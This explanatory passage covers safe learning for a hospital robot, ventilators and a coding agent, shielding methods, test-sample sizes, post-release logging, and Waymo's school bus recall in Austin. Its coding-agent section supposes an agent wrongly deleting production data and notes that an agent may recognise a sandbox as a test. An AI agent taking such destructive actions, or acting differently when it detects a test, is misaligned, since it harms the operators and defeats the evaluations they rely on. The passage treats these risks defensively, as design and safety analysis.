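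### A robot, a ventilator and a coding agent

The hospital tolerates no collisions between the delivery robot and people, so the robot cannot learn from penalties in the real corridor. A simulator can reproduce the braking and the sight lines. The log shows how often people step out, but it contains too few collisions to learn from. The designers know where the blind corners are, so a shield can act before anyone comes into view, whereas a porter would usually see the nurse too late.

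The robot should therefore train in a simulator where people step out as often as they do in the log. It also needs a shield that limits its speed to 1 metre per second within 3 metres of a blind corner. Travelling the 3 metres before and after a corner then takes 6 seconds, instead of 3 seconds at 2 metres per second, so passing 20 corners adds only one minute to a shift.

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe unaided, and its controller sets the size, pressure and rate of the breaths. Too much pressure can injure the lungs, and too little air deprives the body of oxygen. No hospital could let a controller learn by trial and error on patients. Simulators reproduce the mechanics of a single breath well but not lung damage that builds up over days. Hospital records cover days of treatment, but the sickest patients tend to get the highest pressures, so a controller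 trained on them may wrongly attribute deaths from the illness to the pressure.

The immediate danger is easier to specify. At the end of a breath, the pressure in the lungs is roughly

> pressure = volume of the breath / compliance + baseline pressure

where compliance measures how easily the lungs stretch. Doctors commonly try to keep this pressure below 30 centimetres of water. With a breath of 480 millilitres, a compliance of 40 and a baseline of 8, it is 20. If the lungs stiffen and compliance falls to 20, the same breath produces 32, and a shield would cut it to 440 millilitres. To deliver as much air per minute as before, the controller would have to raise the rate from 16 breaths a minute to about 17.5. A shield that limited pressure without also checking the air supply could trade one harm for another.

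The controller should therefore learn from records, and a shield should check every breath. A doctor or nurse should approve larger changes to the settings, since there is usually time to ask. The hospital needs a supervised clinical trial to check for slow lung damage, which no sensor detects early enough.

For a coding agent with access to production systems, a sandbox simulates the deletion of a database almost perfectly, though the agent may recognise the sandbox as a test. Past transcripts contain few deletions, so designers have to vary those examples and add conversations about the risks. Software can hold obviously destructive commands until a person approves them, but a harmless-looking script may delete data too. Designers should use all three methods and also make deletions reversible.

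Suppose that after training, the agent makes 2,000 attempts a day and wrongly tries to delete production data in 1 of every 10,000. With no further protection, the company would lose data every five days. If reviewers stop 95% of these deletions, it loses data every 100 days. If the system also keeps deleted data for a week, and staff notice 99% of wrong deletions in that time, the company permanently loses data about once in 27 years. This assumes that the protections fail independently, but at PocketOS one command erased both the database and its backups.

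### Evidence on combined methods

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) combined logged data with a shield. A group of neural networks was trained on a million recorded transitions to predict how each action changes the state. A policy then learned by acting in the task, while a control barrier function, like the one described earlier, used these predictions to correct the policy's actions. Another network learned to anticipate the corrections, so the barrier function had less to correct as training went on.

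The filter limits how much of the safety margin *h* the robot can use up at each step, and allows for uncertainty in the prediction. Suppose the delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and the limit is 2, so the margin is 0.5. If the margin may shrink by at most a fifth per step, it must stay at or above 0.4 at the next step, so the speed can rise to at most 1.6. If the policy's action would bring the predicted speed to 1.58, give or take 0.06, the filter reduces the acceleration until the prediction is 1.54, which keeps the speed within 1.6 even with the error. If no action satisfies the condition, the filter permits a breach but keeps it small.

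Designers who copy the method should check the sign of the allowance for uncertainty. The paper's formula subtracts it from the predicted state. If *h* is the speed limit minus the speed, the subtraction makes the robot look slower, and so safer, than predicted.

Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE on three simulated bodies that hop, walk or run under a speed limit, with five training runs of a million steps each. It had fewer violations than three methods that limit average cost, even though their cost limit was set to zero. Its rewards were broadly comparable, but the Lagrangian version of TRPO, an older relative of PPO, earned more on two tasks while breaking the speed limit far more often. The paper plots the violations without listing them. It counts them in test episodes run after each update, so the results do not show how many happened during training. CAPSULE also learned from a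 million recorded steps before its million steps of practice.

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that trains on a mixture of recorded data and its own experience. Recorded data make up most of the mixture at first and half by the end. A "learner" proposes actions to maximise reward, and a "guardian" replaces each unsafe proposal with the nearest action that a rule allows. The designers have to write this rule beforehand.

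In the game *Seaquest*, the guardian clearly delayed the first violation, but the agent still broke a safety rule too soon to be ready for use in a hospital. The median test run with the guardian lasted 9,634 steps before the first violation, or about 11 minutes of play at 15 decisions a second. With the best alternative, a shield based on a classifier, the median was 4,156 steps, or about five minutes.

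In Cai and colleagues' full method, the agent considers only actions the shield would allow when it estimates the value of a future state. They removed this restriction in six games but still let the shield block actions. The agent then kept less than a third of the shield's benefit to the score in four games, and none of it in *Breakout* and *Qbert*. An agent that plans on actions its shield will block apparently learns the wrong values, so designers who add a shield should also change how the agent estimates values.

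This evidence is preliminary. The paper reports a score of 7,245 for the method on *Seaquest* in one table and 3,062 in another without explaining the difference, and two figures in the appendix still have placeholder captions. Both combinations outperformed the methods they were compared with in simulation, but neither paper includes a test on a real machine.

### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a finished policy completes *n* independent trials without a violation. If its true violation rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Designers can find the highest rate that is still plausible by setting this chance to 5%:

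> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

This is known as the rule of three. After 300 collision-free passes, the designers can be 95% confident that the robot's collision rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they need three million passes without a collision. With one collision in *n* passes, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and with two it rises to 6.3/*n*.

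A policy has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. Suppose the limit is one collision in 20,000 passes, so the test takes 60,000 passes. A robot whose true rate is a third of the limit would average one collision per test and would finish without a collision only 37% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its rate must be about a thirtieth of the limit. The designers should also fix the number of trials in advance. If they change the policy after a failure, they have to restart the count.

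The classic illustration comes from Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a test fleet would have to drive

> 3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

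Larger fleets can cover the required miles sooner. Waymo's driverless taxis were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025). At that pace, 275 million miles takes about two years and eight months. But the rule of three applies to a policy that does not change, and Waymo updates its software regularly. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that most of the company's miles were on earlier versions, so they are weak evidence about the current one. If a version runs for eight weeks before a major change, the fleet drives only 16 million miles on it.

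Trials must also be independent, and repeated passes round the same corner are not. If the 60,000 passes covered only 20 corners, they are strong evidence about those 20, but for corners in another hospital the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 60,000. Even if none of the 20 was dangerous, as many as 14% of all corners could still be.

Designers can reduce the number of trials by estimating separately how often a hazard arises and how often the agent causes harm when it does. If someone steps out at the worst moment once in 1,000 passes, keeping the collision rate below one in a million passes means hitting that person in fewer than one in 1,000 such encounters. To show this, the hospital can stage 3,000 encounters with a dummy instead of waiting for them to occur over three million passes. This method works only for hazards that the designers have thought of, and only if their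 estimate of how often people step out is right. Data on near misses, reweighted simulation and off-policy evaluation can reduce the number of trials further, but they have the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

A gradual release limits the damage if all these estimates are wrong. After *n* trials without a violation, the next *n*/10 trials should have at most 0.3 violations on average, at the same level of confidence. A hospital that has completed 3,000 supervised passes without a violation could therefore allow 300 unsupervised ones in one ward, check the results, and then expand. The tests at each stage must use the exact version that will go into service, with the shield on. Tests in a simulator with the shield off will show how much the agent depends on it.

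### What to log after release, and when to retrain

Collisions should be too rare after release to show whether the robot is becoming less safe. The hospital should therefore record:

- every blocked action, with the situation, the action the robot proposed and the shield's estimate of the risk
- every near miss, with the closest distance and the robot's speed
- the severity of every violation, since a collision at 2 metres per second carries 100 times the energy of one at 0.2
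- the exact time of each event, so that staff can spot runs of violations
- the number of passes and the software version, without which nobody can calculate a rate or compare it with an earlier one

Runs of violations matter because an average can hide them. If a fleet of robots averages one minor violation a month and the events are independent, the chance of three falling on the same day at some point in a year is about 0.2%. Three in a day would almost certainly have a common cause, such as a faulty update or a newly polished floor, and staff should stop the robots without waiting to identify it.

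Near misses and blocked actions happen often enough that a simple alarm can be based on their counts. If the shield normally blocks 40 actions a month, the count typically varies by about six (√40) by chance, so a month with 60 or more blocked actions warrants an investigation.

Retraining helps when the robot has met situations that its training data lacked, or when conditions have changed. It is the wrong response to a broken sensor or a badly written rule, because the robot may learn to work around the fault in some situations but not others. A sensible order is to restrict the robot first, find the cause, add the case to the simulator and to a permanent set of tests, and only then retrain the robot or correct the software. The new version has to pass both the old tests and the new one, since any change can break something that used to work.

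### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

An update of that kind affected Waymo's cars in 2025. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its signals on. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes classified one of the cars as an obstruction when it had stopped for a school bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

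The first event that Waymo traces to this fault happened on 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, found the fault and wrote a correction. The company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which needed no new software because they already had the correction.

The Austin school district (Austin ISD) has cameras on its buses and kept its own count. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 violations, five of them after 5 November. Later totals come from Community Impact (2025), from a district police official whom Koopman quotes, and from The Texas Tribune (2026). The Tribune's total counts tickets instead of recorded violations.

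| Period | Stage | New violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | Before the correction | 14 | 14 |
| 5 to 14 November | During installation | 5 | 19 |
| To 11 December | After installation | 1 | 20 |
| To mid-January 2026 | After the recall | 4 | 24 |
| To 9 March | After the recall | 1 | 25 |

The district concluded on 20 November that the update was not working. That was premature, because some cars did not yet have the correction and all 19 violations had happened by 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Later counts are better evidence. The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the installation was complete. It recorded six more in the following 16 weeks, or just under one every two weeks of school if three of those weeks were holidays. The correction probably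 prevented many violations, but not all.

One reason is that the engineers had fixed only one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but the district recorded 19 violations over the same autumn. A district official told School Transportation News that some cars passed the bus without stopping, which doesn't match Waymo's description of cars that stopped or slowed and then moved off.

A violation on 12 January 2026 had yet another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The request for help worked as designed, but the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. A shield that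 kept the car still whenever its own sensors suggested an active school bus could have prevented the violation, though the car would have had to wait briefly.

In Waymo's account, engineers noticed a pattern in the records, worked out why two of the software's priorities conflicted, and changed the software in the whole fleet. This took eight weeks from the first known event. The account doesn't describe any car learning from a negative reward to stop passing buses. A learning agent could have learned from a penalty only that some action had turned out badly, and the penalty would not have corrected the remote worker's answer. The city's fines were not a training signal either. The Texas Tribune reports that Waymo paid its 25 tickets on time. At $300 each, they would have come to $7,500.

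The district's police official said about 98% of drivers ticketed that autumn did not get a second ticket. Koopman infers that people are more trainable than Waymo's cars. This is not quite fair, because it compares individual drivers with a fleet of about 200 cars running the same software, and a taxi that drives all day encounters more buses than a private car. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus, but none of the published counts include the number of encounters.

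Koopman's other criticism is stronger. He argues that Waymo should have avoided stopped school buses until it could show that the problem was solved. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when school buses were running, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, until it had a reliable fix, but Waymo declined. Waymo did restrict its cars in response to other faults. When some drove into standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits on its service while it was still developing a fix, according to NHTSA (2026). After failures in freeway construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes, according to another NHTSA recall report (2026).

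The case is still open. In November 2026, NHTSA began a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the installation was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In the Austin count, 19 of 25 incidents came earlier, so the regulator must be counting a different set. The rate of incidents may still have fallen after the installation, because the later period is longer. A recall query can lead to a further recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed. Waymo has reported no collisions linked to the fault.

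Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. If that is right, and it covers about 20 school weeks in Austin, the rule of three puts the current rate there below 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it was in autumn 2025. The estimate assumes that the cars still meet as many buses and that the district still tickets every violation. Outsiders cannot check the estimate against NHTSA's total, which is confidential.
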